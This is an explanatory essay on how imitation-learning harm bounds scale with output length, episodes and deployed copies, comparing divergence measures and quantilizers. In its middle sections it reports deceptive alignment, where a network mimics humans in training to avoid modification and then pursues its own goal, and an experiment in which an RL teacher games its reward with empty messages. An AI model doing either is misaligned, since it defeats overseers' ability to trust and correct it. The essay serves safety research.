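# How inherited harm bounds scale with output length, episode count and number of deployed copies

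## What it means to inherit a harm bound from a human

An inherited harm bound is a safety guarantee that some researchers hope to get from imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying recorded behavior, usually a person's. The reasoning is that if the person would rarely cause a certain harm, and the system acts nearly as the person would, then the system will rarely cause that harm either. The first stage of training a language model is a form of imitation learning, since the model learns to predict, one word fragment at a time, what people wrote. A small gap between the system's behavior and the person's remains at every step, and a deployed system takes many steps because its outputs are long, its tasks are many and thousands of copies may run at once. How fast the guarantee weakens as output length and the numbers of tasks and copies grow depends on how one measures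 the gap and on how rare the harm was to begin with.

### Demonstrators, policies and trajectories

The demonstrator is the person whose behavior the system copies, and the imitator is the learned system. Each has a policy, a rule that gives a probability to every possible action in every situation. The rule has to be probabilistic because someone who answered the same email twice would not write the same reply. The simplest way to learn a policy is behavior cloning, which Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe as ordinary supervised prediction. It uses recordings of the demonstrator to fit a policy that predicts the recorded action from the recorded situation. They call the demonstrator an "expert", as most of the field does, but stress that the expert's policy is arbitrary and need not be a good one, since the mathematics concerns only how closely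 the imitator resembles the demonstrator.

For a language model the actions are tokens (words or pieces of words), and the situation is the prompt plus everything written so far. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, point out that next-token prediction, the standard way to train such a model, is a special case of behavior cloning. A trajectory is the whole sequence of actions and observations in one run. For a model that only writes, it is the whole text. Its probability is a product with one factor per token:

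P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

T is the horizon, the number of tokens in the run. P is the demonstrator's distribution over trajectories and Q is the imitator's, with prompts drawn from the same source in both cases. Q is a product of the same form as P, with slightly different factors.

A run of this kind is an episode if the situation starts afresh when it ends. That assumption does not always hold. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gives the example of a driving system, which has episodes if it receives a new car after every crash, but not if it has only one car. A chatbot that answers strangers' questions is fairly close to the first case, while an agent that manages one client's account for a year is closer to the second.

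With a language model, it is also less clear who the demonstrator is. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, developers train on almost all sources of written text, not one person's, so P is a blend of a vast number of writers. If one writer in 10,000 causes some harm in one episode out of 100, and nobody else ever does, the blend causes it once in a million episodes, which hides that writer's much higher rate. The models people use are also not pure imitators. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all current cutting-edge language models as reinforcement-learning agents, which training pushes toward higher reward while a penalty keeps them near a purely predictive "base policy". An inherited harm bound applies first to that base policy, and extending it to the finished product requires a further argument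 about how far the later training has moved the model.

### The argument and its simplest inequality

Let the harm event B be the set of all trajectories that count as causing a particular harm. B might contain every text that reveals a customer's password, or every sequence of actions that deletes a hospital's records.

1. The demonstrator rarely causes the harm, so P(B) is small.
2. The imitator behaves much as the demonstrator does, so Q is close to P.
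3. Therefore the imitator rarely causes the harm, so Q(B) is small.

To turn this into a bound, "close" needs a number. The most direct choice is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. B is one of those events, so Q(B) cannot exceed P(B) by more than that distance:

Q(B) ≤ P(B) + TV(P, Q)

Rohatgi and colleagues use a similar argument to show that, if one grades texts on any scale from 0 to 1, the imitator's average grade falls short of the demonstrator's by at most the Hellinger distance, another measure of the gap between two distributions. If every harmful text gets 0 and every other text gets 1, their inequality becomes the one above, with Hellinger distance in place of total variation.

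The inequality is useful because nobody needs to describe B. A single distance covers every harm, including harms that nobody has thought of. But the same distance is added to the human's probability of causing a harm, however small that probability is. Suppose the distance is 0.01. For a harm that the human causes once in a million episodes, the bound on the imitator is 0.010001. For a harm that the human causes once in a trillion episodes, it is 0.010000000001. The human causes the second harm a million times less often, but the bound on the imitator is only about 0.01% lower.

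A better proof would not fix this, because an imitator that behaves exactly like the human in 99 episodes out of 100, and causes the once-in-a-trillion harm in the remaining one, is at a total variation distance of about 0.01 from the human. Ruling out such an imitator requires a measure of divergence that is more sensitive to rare events. Cohen and colleagues argue that we should worry much less when an event's probability rises from 1% to 2% than when it rises from one in a billion to 1%, because people have usually kept an event that rare for a good reason. The two changes are practically the same size in total variation distance.

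An upper bound on the probability of harm is vacuous when it is 1 or more, because every probability is at most 1. A bound that is informative for one episode can become vacuous over many. For example, a limit of 0.01 per episode constrains a single conversation, but over 100 or more conversations the limits add up to at least 1, so the total doesn't rule out harm being certain.

The bound assumes a safe demonstrator, because any harm in P raises the limit on harm in Q. It also assumes that the imitator stays close to the demonstrator in the situations it actually meets. The imitator's own actions partly determine those situations, and Foster and colleagues describe how small early deviations can lead it into ones where it copies the demonstrator less accurately.

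### Cohen and Hutter's informal version

The best-known statement of the argument in words is about human extinction. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would very likely not take control of humanity and then cause or allow its extinction. They write that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that did both would therefore be an extremely poor imitation and easy to tell from a person, but an advanced imitator will probably imitate people well. The claims about humans imply that P(B) is tiny, and the claim about advanced imitators implies that Q is close to P.

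Most of the article answers six earlier arguments for the opposite conclusion, all of which give reasons why Q might differ from P where that would be dangerous. David Krueger suggested in 2019 that "accomplish this optimally" may be a simpler rule than "accomplish this as a human would", so a learner might settle on the optimal version, which could involve seizing control. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to fit its whole dataset, and that a rule is cumbersome if it has people act like people in nearly all contexts but optimally in a few special ones. Gwern Branwen imagined in 2022 an imitator that continues its own text as the origin story of a superintelligent AI. Cohen and Hutter reply that human authors do not know how to take over the world, so a faithful imitation of such a story contains no working plan.

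The most serious argument against an inherited harm bound is one that Cohen and Hutter reconstruct from Evan Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 work on deceptive alignment. In this scenario, a goal-directed part of the network lets human-like output through during training to avoid being changed, then pursues its own goal after deployment. The measured gap between Q and P would then be tiny on the training data and enormous afterward. Cohen and Hutter object that during training such a part would only approve the output of the part that imitates humans, which they say a rock could do, so training should tend to replace it with something simpler or more useful. They concede that their objection is not conclusive and depends on the network's architecture.

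Even if we grant all six replies, two difficulties remain. The first is that the historical record reflects what people were able to do as well as what they were willing to do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* lists several means that imitators could acquire and no demonstrator had: software tools, fast automated search, and high-bandwidth communication among millions of collaborating instances. Cohen and Hutter can fall back on their claim that few humans would accept extinction even if they had total control. That seems right, but no human has ever had such control, and the claim doesn't include an estimate of how few.

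The other difficulty is deciding what "imitates well" has to mean. If the total variation distance between the human and the imitator is TV, a judge who sees one trajectory and guesses which of them produced it is right with probability at most ½ + ½·TV. At a distance of one in a million, even the best possible judge does practically no better than a coin toss. Yet an imitator at that distance could cause the catastrophe once in a million episodes. Over a billion episodes, that would be about a thousand catastrophes, and even one is too many if the catastrophe is extinction. The catastrophe itself would easily distinguish the imitator from a human, but that is little help to anyone testing the imitator beforehand.

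Cohen and Hutter give no rate per token, per episode or per copy. They conclude that an advanced imitator would likely behave a certain way, but what "likely" means depends on how many times the imitator will act.

### Tokens, episodes and copies

A deployment's total output depends on three counts: tokens per episode, episodes per copy, and the number of copies. The running example is a model that writes 1,000 tokens per episode, runs 10,000 episodes per copy per year, and exists in 100,000 copies. Each copy writes 10 million tokens a year, and the whole deployment runs 10⁹ episodes and writes 10¹² tokens a year.

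This is a modest deployment by current standards. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that Google's model API now handles nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. At that rate, 10¹² tokens take about half an hour. The figure probably includes input as well as output, so it isn't strictly comparable with the running example, but no plausible correction would make the example look large.

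Now take two harms. The human causes a minor one, say a careless disclosure of someone's private details, in 10⁻⁶ of episodes. The human causes a grave one, with many deaths, in 10⁻¹² of episodes. Suppose too that the imitation is perfect, so that Q equals P and the distance is zero. The expected number of harms is then just the rate times the number of episodes:

| | Per episode | One copy, per year | All 100,000 copies, per year |
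|---|---|---|---|
| Minor harm | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| Grave harm | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁸ | 0.001 |

So a flawless imitator causes about 1,000 minor harms a year, even though the guarantee holds exactly. A person who worked through 10,000 such episodes a year for 40 years would have about a one-in-three chance of ever causing the minor harm, and colleagues would reasonably call that person careful. The deployment runs as many episodes in a year as 100,000 such people, so it causes as many minor harms as they would. The same arithmetic gives one expected grave harm in a thousand years, which is reassuring. These figures don't include any harm added by a gap between Q and P.

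A relative guarantee limits the imitator's rate of harm to a stated multiple c of the demonstrator's, so that Q(B) ≤ c · P(B). An absolute guarantee limits the whole deployment to a stated number of harms in a stated period, such as ten minor harms a year. With c = 2, the deployment in the running example could cause up to 2,000 minor harms and 0.002 grave ones a year without breaking the relative guarantee. Even perfect imitation, for which c = 1, would exceed the absolute limit of ten minor harms by a factor of 100. Better imitation cannot close that gap, so the operator would need a more careful demonstrator, fewer episodes, or a safeguard outside the imitator that catches harms before they happen.

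Imitation can in principle offer guarantees relative to the human's rate of harm, and Cohen and colleagues accordingly described their imitator as relatively "safe". Their theorem limits the imitator's rate by a more complicated function of P(B) than a fixed multiple. The simple inequality with total variation distance gives a relative guarantee only if the distance is comparable to P(B). Using it to hold the imitator to twice the human's rate of the grave harm would require a distance of no more than one in a trillion per episode.

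## Which measures of divergence protect against rare harms

Total variation distance does not protect against rare, grave harms because it counts all misplaced probability equally, whether the imitator puts it on an odd phrase or on a catastrophe. Other measures give more weight to probability that the imitator puts on outputs the human would almost never produce. These measures differ greatly in how much protection they give, and ordinary training controls one of the weakest.

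The bounds below all concern one trajectory and are derived the same way. If we record only whether a trajectory belongs to the harm event B, the result is a coin flip that comes up "harm" with probability P(B) for the human and Q(B) for the imitator. Discarding information can't make two distributions easier to tell apart, so the divergence between the two coins is at most the divergence between the full distributions (the data processing inequality). Writing out the divergence between the coins and solving for Q(B) gives an upper limit on the imitator's rate of harm. Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure*, derive limits for nine divergences this way and show that they are the best possible given only P(B) and the divergence.

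A good test case is the earlier imitator, here called the lapsing imitator, that copies the human except in one episode out of 100, when it causes the once-in-a-trillion harm. A measure that protects against rare harms should give a large divergence between the lapsing imitator and the human.

### Bounds that add a constant

The lapsing imitator has a total variation distance of 0.01, and the limit is Q(B) ≤ P(B) + TV. Capping this distance can protect very poorly. Cohen and colleagues prove that when an optimizer adjusts a policy to earn more reward, subject to a cap on total variation distance from the original policy, the only actions that become more likely are the ones that maximize reward. This holds even if the original policy was a perfect copy of a trustworthy human.

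Squared Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the probabilities:

H² = Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²

The sum runs over all trajectories x. For the two coins, it follows that √Q(B) can exceed √P(B) by at most H, so

Q(B) ≤ (√P(B) + H)²

If the human almost never causes the harm, the Hellinger limit is close to H², which is much smaller than H when H is small. At H = 0.01, total variation distance can be as large as 0.01, which allows the harm in 1% of episodes, while the Hellinger limit allows it in about 0.01%. But the Hellinger limit is practically the same whether the human causes the harm once in a trillion episodes or never. The lapsing imitator has an H² of 0.01.

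The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the human to the imitator is an average, over the trajectories that the human produces, of the log-ratio of the two probabilities:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. When P(B) is close to zero, comparing the coins gives approximately

Q(B) ≤ 1 − e^(−KL(P‖Q))

A divergence of one nat allows the harm in up to 63% of episodes, and 0.01 nats allows it in up to about 1%. For small values, the limit nearly equals the divergence, so limiting the imitator to about one harm in a trillion episodes would require a divergence of about 10⁻¹² nats.

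KL(P‖Q) can be small even when the imitator Q causes harm much more often than the human P. The lapsing imitator gives ordinary human trajectories 99% of the probability they should have, so KL(P‖Q) is about ln(1/0.99), or 0.01 nats. The harm adds practically nothing to this value, because KL(P‖Q) averages over what the human does and the human almost never causes this harm. The value would be about the same if the missing 1% had gone to harmless spelling mistakes.

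For a rare harm, then, each of these three limits amounts to a constant that depends only on the divergence. They act as additive bounds, even when they aren't written that way, and the constant is much larger than the human's own rate unless the divergence is about as small as that rate.

### Reversing the KL divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric. Exchanging the two distributions gives

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x) / P(x))

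The average is now over the imitator's actions. The lapsing imitator causes the harm in 1% of episodes, which is 10¹⁰ times the human's probability, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 23. Averaged over all episodes, the divergence is 0.22 nats, 22 times its value in the other direction. If the human never caused the harm, the divergence would be infinite.

Comparing the coins gives an inequality that *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) states for all pairs of distributions and all events. In this notation it is

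Q(B) · ln(1/P(B)) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln 2

and therefore

Q(B) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln 2) / ln(1/P(B))

The human's rate of harm now affects the limit substantially, but only through its logarithm. Suppose KL(Q‖P) is 1 nat and the human causes the harm once in a billion episodes. The limit is then 1.69/20.7, or about 8%. The formula is slightly loose, and solving the comparison of coins exactly lowers the limit to 5.9%. It can't be lowered further, because an imitator 1 nat from the human can cause the harm in 5.9% of episodes, which is 59 million times the human's rate. If the human caused the harm a thousand times less often, the exact limit would be 4.3%.

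*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) gives the divergence that results from forcing a random outcome into a chosen set while leaving everything else unchanged. If the set has probability p, the divergence is ln(1/p). Making a one-in-a-million harm certain therefore takes 13.8 nats, and a one-in-a-trillion harm takes 27.6. Because KL divergence is an average over episodes, an imitator limited to 1 nat can still cause the one-in-a-trillion harm in about one episode out of 28.

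When the divergence is small, the ln 2 in the formula becomes the larger part of it and the result is needlessly weak. Liu and colleagues' version has a free positive number c:

Q(B) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(1 + P(B)(e^c − 1))] / c

Setting c to ln(1/P(B)) gives the simpler formula, but a smaller c gives a tighter limit when the two distributions are close. For the once-in-a-billion harm at 0.01 nats, the simpler formula gives a limit of 3.4%, and the best choice of c gives 0.08%. The 0.08% limit is about a twelfth of the limit from 0.01 nats in the other direction, but it still allows a rate nearly a million times the human's.

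### Bounds that scale with the human's rate

Rényi divergence raises the ratio of probabilities to a power a, its order, before averaging, so that extreme ratios dominate:

D_a(Q‖P) = (1/(a − 1)) · ln Σ P(x) (Q(x)/P(x))^a

Van Erven and Harremoës show that the Rényi divergence of Q from P never decreases as its order rises. At order 1 it equals KL(Q‖P), and as the order goes to infinity it becomes the max-divergence, the logarithm of the largest ratio of Q's probability to P's for any outcome. A bound of 1 nat at order 10 is therefore stronger than a bound of 1 nat at order 2.

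Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, uses it to limit bad outcomes in a setting that is mathematically the same as this one. Differential privacy is a way of publishing statistics so that adding or removing one person's record hardly changes the probabilities of the published results. The distributions with and without the record play the parts of Q and P, and a bad outcome might be a higher insurance premium. For orders above 1, the limit is

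Q(B) ≤ (e^D · P(B))^((a−1)/a)

If D = 1 and the human causes a harm once in a trillion episodes, the limit at order 2, where the exponent is ½, is 1.6 in a million. At order 10, where the exponent is 0.9, it is 4 in 100 billion. The harm stays rare in both cases, though at order 2 its rate can grow more than a millionfold.

The same loss of a square root appears in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2018), which studies how sensitive the logarithm of a rare event's probability is to a model's parameters. The standard bound uses a variance and grows as one over the square root of the event's probability. For a one-in-a-trillion event, the bound is of order a million, though one would expect the true sensitivity to be of order one. The paper replaces the variance with an average of exponentials, which gives much more weight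 to extreme ratios, and the new bound covers every event of a given rarity at once.

Max-divergence removes the exponent altogether:

D_∞(Q‖P) = ln max (Q(x)/P(x)), and so Q(B) ≤ e^(D_∞) · P(B)

This bound is multiplicative, so if D_∞ is 0.69, the imitator causes any harm at most twice as often as the human, and a one-in-a-trillion harm becomes at worst a two-in-a-trillion harm. The lapsing imitator has a D_∞ of 23.0 (its Rényi divergence of order 2 is 18.4), so a cap of 0.69 rules it out.

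Conversely, suppose Q(B) ≤ c · P(B) for every possible harm B. Since B could be a single trajectory, the ratio of Q to P is at most c on every trajectory, so D_∞ is at most ln c. A relative guarantee that covers every harm is therefore equivalent to a cap on max-divergence.

The table compares the measures for the one-in-a-trillion harm. Its third column gives the exact limit from comparing coins, which is sometimes lower than the limit from the simpler formula beside it.

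| Measure | Limit on Q(B) | Exact limit if the measure is 0.01 | Largest value that guarantees at most twice the human's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | P(B) + TV | 0.01 | 10⁻¹² |
| Squared Hellinger | (√P(B) + H)² | 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| KL(P‖Q) | about 1 − e^(−KL) | 0.01 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| KL(Q‖P) | (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/P(B)) | 0.0005 | 4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Rényi, order 2 | (e^D · P(B))^(1/2) | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹² |
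| Rényi, order 10 | (e^D · P(B))^(9/10) | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Max-divergence | e^D · P(B) | 1.01 × 10⁻¹² | 0.69 |

The last column is stricter than the third. KL(Q‖P) and the Rényi divergences rise noticeably when a rare harm becomes common, but they are averages, so doubling the rate of something that happens once in a trillion episodes barely changes them. A Rényi divergence of 0.02 guarantees that the rate of such a harm at most doubles only if the order is about 40 or higher. Order 2 could be enough for an operator who would accept one grave harm in ten million episodes, but not for one who wants to promise "no more than twice as often as a person".

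Max-divergence can also be too strict. An imitator that uses some harmless phrase a thousand times as often as the human has a max-divergence of at least 6.9, and is no more dangerous for it. The usual remedy in differential privacy is to allow a small exception:

Q(B) ≤ e^ε · P(B) + δ

For a given factor γ = e^ε, Liu and colleagues show that the smallest δ that works for every event is the hockey-stick divergence, which equals total variation distance at γ = 1. For the lapsing imitator, this divergence is still 0.01 at γ = 2 and doesn't reach zero until γ is about 10¹⁰. Allowing a nonzero δ therefore brings back the problem with additive bounds, because δ has to be small compared with the probability of the harm. Mironov reports that the standard advice in privacy is to keep δ far below one over the number of people in the database. He also notes that the same δ can describe two different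 failures, one in which protection weakens slightly and one in which it disappears. For an imitator, a δ of one in a million could mean slightly higher rates of many harms or a catastrophe once in a million episodes.

### Why the direction of the divergence matters

Next-token training reduces a model's log loss, the average of −ln Q(x) over text that people wrote. That average equals the unpredictability of human text, which no model can change, plus KL(P‖Q). Training therefore reduces KL(P‖Q), the direction of divergence that gives an additive bound. Cohen and colleagues say that, for a policy trained to imitate a trusted one, we can typically expect a small divergence only in this direction.

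Cohen and colleagues are concerned with the later reinforcement learning, whose penalty for leaving the base policy uses the better direction, KL(final policy‖base policy). They show with a small example that a final policy can be close to the base, and the base close to the human, without the final policy being close to the human. In the example, the human never takes a certain action, while the base and final policies both take it with probability 0.005. The divergence from final to base is zero because the two are identical, and the divergence from human to base is about 0.005 nats. But the divergence from final to human is infinite, because the final policy sometimes does something the human never does.

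In practice a good imitator will put some probability on such actions, because it can't rule much out in a situation unlike any in its data. Cohen and colleagues consider a Bayesian imitator, which keeps many hypotheses about the human, weights them by how well they have predicted so far, and acts on the weighted average. Each hypothesis has a twin that makes identical predictions until some unprecedented event, and from then on predicts actions that maximize reward. No data from before the event can distinguish the two. If the imitator favors hypotheses with short programs, the twin starts with less weight only because it needs extra code to describe the event, the reward and the switch. If that code takes Δ bits, the twins keep at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the total weight.

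A reward-seeking policy can then concentrate on what the twins would do, with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about Δ bits. This total does not depend on how safe the human was or on how long the episode lasts after the switch. More training data helps only by using up simple events, so that the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this description length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The theorem concerns an idealized learner that no one can build, so how relevant it is to neural networks is an empirical question.

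They tested part of it with Mixtral, an openly available language model. Mixtral played a student, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning played a teacher, which was rewarded according to how positive the student's replies sounded. Each transcript ran to 256 tokens, over which the teacher's total KL divergence from the plain Mixtral model could not exceed a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then replied with empty messages, which the scoring model rated as neutral, giving the teacher a safe half point each time. The teacher used much of its budget in the first few turns to establish the silence, after which continuing it added very little divergence. With 10 nats, it did this less reliably. GPT-3.5, judging pairs of transcripts, preferred the unmodified model's teaching to the 20-nat teacher's in 89% of comparisons.

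Raising the probability of an event from one in 22,000 episodes to certainty takes a divergence of 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. They conclude that the optimized teacher probably diverged by more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the data, though by no more than 10 nats from the model that imitates them. This is an inference, since nobody measured the rate among people, and silence is a mild failure. The result still shows an optimizer finding behavior to which the imitator assigns too high a probability, and making it common. Lengthening the conversation under the same total budget did not make the silences less frequent, and under a 20-nat budget it made them more frequent. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather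 than the divergence per token.

Cohen and colleagues defend KL(Q‖P) as the safer kind of penalty because anything impossible under the base policy stays impossible at any finite divergence. This is true, and total variation distance gives no such guarantee. For harms that are rare but possible, the protection depends on the size of the KL budget. A budget of 20 nats is enough for a policy to cause, in every episode, a harm that the base policy causes once in 485 million episodes.

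### Quantilizers

A designer can create a multiplicative bound by building it into how the system chooses actions. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such a design in 2016 and called it a quantilizer. It takes a distribution of actions, such as those a human might choose, ranks them by how well they serve a stated goal, and picks at random from the top fraction q. At q = 1 it imitates the human. As q approaches zero, its choice approaches the best-scoring action the human might take.

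*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the property that makes quantilization safe. Keeping only the top fraction q of actions and rescaling their probabilities multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q, so the max-divergence from the human is at most ln(1/q). If every action has an unknown, non-negative cost, the quantilizer's expected cost is also at most 1/q times the human's. MIRI's *New paper*, which announces Taylor's work, gives this limit as 10 times for the top 10% of actions and 100 times for the top 1%. It adds that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit costs in this way.

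A 0.1-quantilizer is 2.3 nats from the human under every order of Rényi divergence, which follows from van Erven and Harremoës' result about forcing an outcome into a set. This limits rare harms much more tightly than a KL penalty alone. Suppose the human causes some harm once in a trillion choices. The quantilizer can cause it at most ten times in a trillion, whereas a policy known only to have a KL(Q‖P) of 2.3 nats could, by the simple formula, cause it in nearly 11% of choices.

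The idea extends to Markov decision processes, tasks in which each action affects the state that the agent faces next. Each state carries an unknown penalty, and the only assumption is that the human's policy incurs an expected penalty of at most 1. The worst case puts the entire penalty on the state that the agent visits most often relative to the human. The agent's expected penalty is then e^D, where D is the max-divergence between their distributions of visited states, with later states counting for less. The best policy under this worst case maximizes expected reward minus a multiple of e^D, and a computer can find it in polynomial time if the task is fully known. Max-divergence appears here because the location of the penalty is unknown. However, since penalties belong to single states, the bound does not cover harm from a pattern of individually harmless actions unless the state keeps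 a record of them.

The factor 1/q does not capture all the limits of quantilizers. MIRI's announcement reports that they do badly in repeated games (two independent choices at q = 0.1 already allow a factor of 100) and where ordinary human actions tend to have extreme consequences. The bound is also relative to the quantilizer's starting distribution, and Carey notes that a learned quantilizer only approximates the distribution the theorem covers, because it has only samples from the human. He trained quantilizers on recorded play in three simulated tasks, each with a misleading reward. They beat the pure reward maximizers, which gamed the reward in all three. Compared with plain imitation, they did clearly better in one task, a hopping robot, at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

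If the starting distribution is a trained imitator, the factor 1/q multiplies the imitator's rate of harm. Max-divergence bounds can be combined by multiplying the ratios. For example, if the final policy is within a factor of 10 of the imitator, and the imitator is within a factor of 2 of the human, then the final policy is within a factor of 20 of the human. But the bound between the imitator and the human, the factor of 2 in this example, is missing.

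### Whether ordinary training can supply a multiplicative bound

Log loss depends on how much probability an imitator moves away from text humans would write, and hardly at all on which other text receives it. If the lapsing imitator writes 1,000 tokens per episode, its loss is 0.00001 nats per token higher than a perfect imitator's. Another imitator with the same loss might put the misplaced probability on typing errors. Reducing the loss further lowers the total probability that can be misplaced, which tightens the additive bound, but it does not cap the ratio for any particular harm.

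More data does not solve this at realistic scales. After n episodes without a given harm, a human rate of zero and a human rate somewhat below 1/n fit the record about equally well. For a one-in-a-trillion harm, confirming from frequencies alone that an imitator's rate is within a factor of two of the human rate would take trillions of human episodes. A person completing 10,000 episodes a year would need 100 million years to produce one trillion.

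Bayesian imitation can limit how much the imitator underestimates the probability of a sequence, but an inherited harm bound needs a limit on how much it overestimates. The imitator's distribution Q is a weighted sum of its hypotheses. If the true human distribution P is one of them and starts with weight w, Q gives every sequence at least w times its probability under P, which caps D_∞(P‖Q). Training directly on KL(Q‖P) would penalize overestimation, but it would require knowing how likely the human was to write each thing the imitator writes, and recordings of the human don't include that.

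This doesn't show that trained models overproduce rare harms. A network that has learned why people avoid some act may give it a very low probability, even after seeing too few examples to estimate its frequency. But that depends on how the network generalizes, which a low log loss doesn't establish.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it. As long as the true human is among those hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the human would, which is a multiplicative bound with a factor of 1. They know of no practical way to compute such an imitator for a large model. It must also be able to stop and ask for help, because its action probabilities add up to less than 1 whenever the hypotheses disagree. If an imitator always acts for itself, its probabilities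 add up to 1, as the human's do, so it can stay at or below the human's probability for every action only by matching the human exactly.

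## How per-token divergence adds up over one output

The bounds so far use the divergence between whole trajectories, but a language model learns and writes one token at a time. To apply them to an output of T tokens, we need to know how T small divergences combine. For most measures, the total is at most T times the per-token value. If the total variation distance is 0.001 per token, for example, the simplest bound is vacuous for any text of 1,000 tokens or more.

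### Following the human and the imitator until they differ

*Computing the partition function of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model is hard on average* (2018), a paper on a model of disordered magnets, uses a second definition of total variation distance to show how the distance adds up. A coupling draws one token from the human's distribution and one from the imitator's, linking the two draws in any way that leaves each distribution unchanged. The total variation distance is the smallest probability of a mismatch that any coupling can achieve. Suppose the human answers "yes" 70% of the time and the imitator 69%, and both otherwise answer "no". A single random number between 0 and 1 can decide both answers, with the human answering "yes" below 0.70 and the imitator below 0.69, so they differ only when the number falls between 0.69 and 0.70.

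Now let the human and the imitator write from the same prompt, with the best coupling at every token. Until they first differ, they have written the same text and so face the same situation. At each token, the chance that they part is the total variation distance between their next-token distributions at that point. If they never part, they have written identical texts, and either both cause the harm or neither does. The imitator can therefore cause a harm that the human does not cause only in runs where they part somewhere. Adding up the chances over T tokens gives

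Q(B) ≤ P(B) + T·e

Here e is the per-token total variation distance, averaged over text the human writes. Averaging over human text is enough because the text before the first difference is shared, so it is also text the human wrote.

If the distance is at most e after every possible preceding text, the two stay together for all T tokens with probability at least (1 − e)^T, so the chance that they part is at most

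1 − (1 − e)^T

*On the tensorization of the variational distance* (Kontorovich, 2024) gives an upper bound of δ + δ′ − δδ′ on the total distance for two independent steps with distances δ and δ′. The last term corrects for counting some runs twice, and it matters only when the total is already large. With e = 0.001, the simple sum reaches 1 at 1,000 tokens, while the sharper formula gives 63%. At 5,000 tokens the sharper formula gives 99.3%, which is too close to 100% to be useful as a safety guarantee.

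In an episode with other participants, T counts only the tokens that the imitator writes. A customer's reply or a web page's contents may depend on everything written so far, but as long as the human and the imitator have written the same text, they can receive the same replies and pages.

### Why rare harms get the linear growth

T·e is an upper limit, and the true distance between two long texts can be much smaller. Kontorovich gives two examples in which the steps are independent and each has a distance of 1/T, so T·e equals 1. In the first, the human never takes a certain action and the imitator takes it with probability 1/T at each step. The total variation distance over T steps exceeds 0.63. In the second, both choose between two options at close to even odds, but the imitator slightly favors one of them. The total variation distance is then at most 1/√T, which is 0.01 for 10,000 steps.

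Small shifts in common choices are hard to detect because ordinary random variation hides them, whereas a single action that the human never takes identifies the imitator at once. Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, give a formula that covers both cases. If the imitator takes an action with probability p at each of T independent steps, and the human with probability q, the total distance is, up to a constant factor, the smallest of three numbers:

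1, T·|p − q| and √T·|p − q| / √((p + q)(2 − p − q))

When q is zero, the second number is the smallest until the total is large, so the distance grows like T. When p and q are both near one half, the third number is smaller and the distance grows like √T. The distance can therefore grow at the slower rate when the imitator differs from the human in style, but not when it occasionally does something the human almost never does. A bound on rare harms has to allow for an imitator of the second kind.

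### Adding up KL divergence

Because a text's probability is a product over its tokens, the logarithm of the ratio between two such probabilities is a sum:

ln(P(x) / Q(x)) = Σ ln(P(x_t | earlier tokens) / Q(x_t | earlier tokens))

Averaging both sides over the human's texts turns the left side into KL(P‖Q) and each term on the right into the average divergence at one token. This is the chain rule for KL divergence. If the average per token is k nats, then

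KL(P‖Q) = T·k

This equality holds however strongly each token depends on earlier ones. The per-token gap k is the part of a model's prediction loss that a perfect imitator would not have. KL(Q‖P) adds up the same way, but with averages over the imitator's own texts.

Pinsker's inequality converts KL divergence into total variation distance:

TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

Over T tokens this gives TV ≤ √(T·k/2), if one adds up the divergences first and then converts the total. Converting at every token and adding the results gives T·√(k/2), which is larger by a factor of √T. With a per-token gap of one millionth of a nat and an output of 10,000 tokens, the total divergence is 0.01 nats, and the first method gives a distance of at most about 0.07. The second method gives 7, which is vacuous because total variation distance cannot exceed 1. The results differ because a slight shift in the probability of a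 common choice adds very little KL divergence. Choosing an option 51% of the time instead of 50% gives a total variation distance of 0.01 but a KL divergence of only about 0.0002 nats.

For a harm that the human practically never causes, the earlier limit of 1 − e^(−KL) is tighter than Pinsker's inequality. With the total from the chain rule, it becomes

Q(B) ≤ 1 − e^(−T·k)

In the example above, this lowers the limit from 7% to 1%. The limit still grows in proportion to T while it is small, and it grows quickly when the per-token gap is larger. At 0.1 nats per token, seven tokens add up to 0.7 nats, which gives a limit of 50.3%. A model with that gap could have an even chance of causing a harm within about five words.

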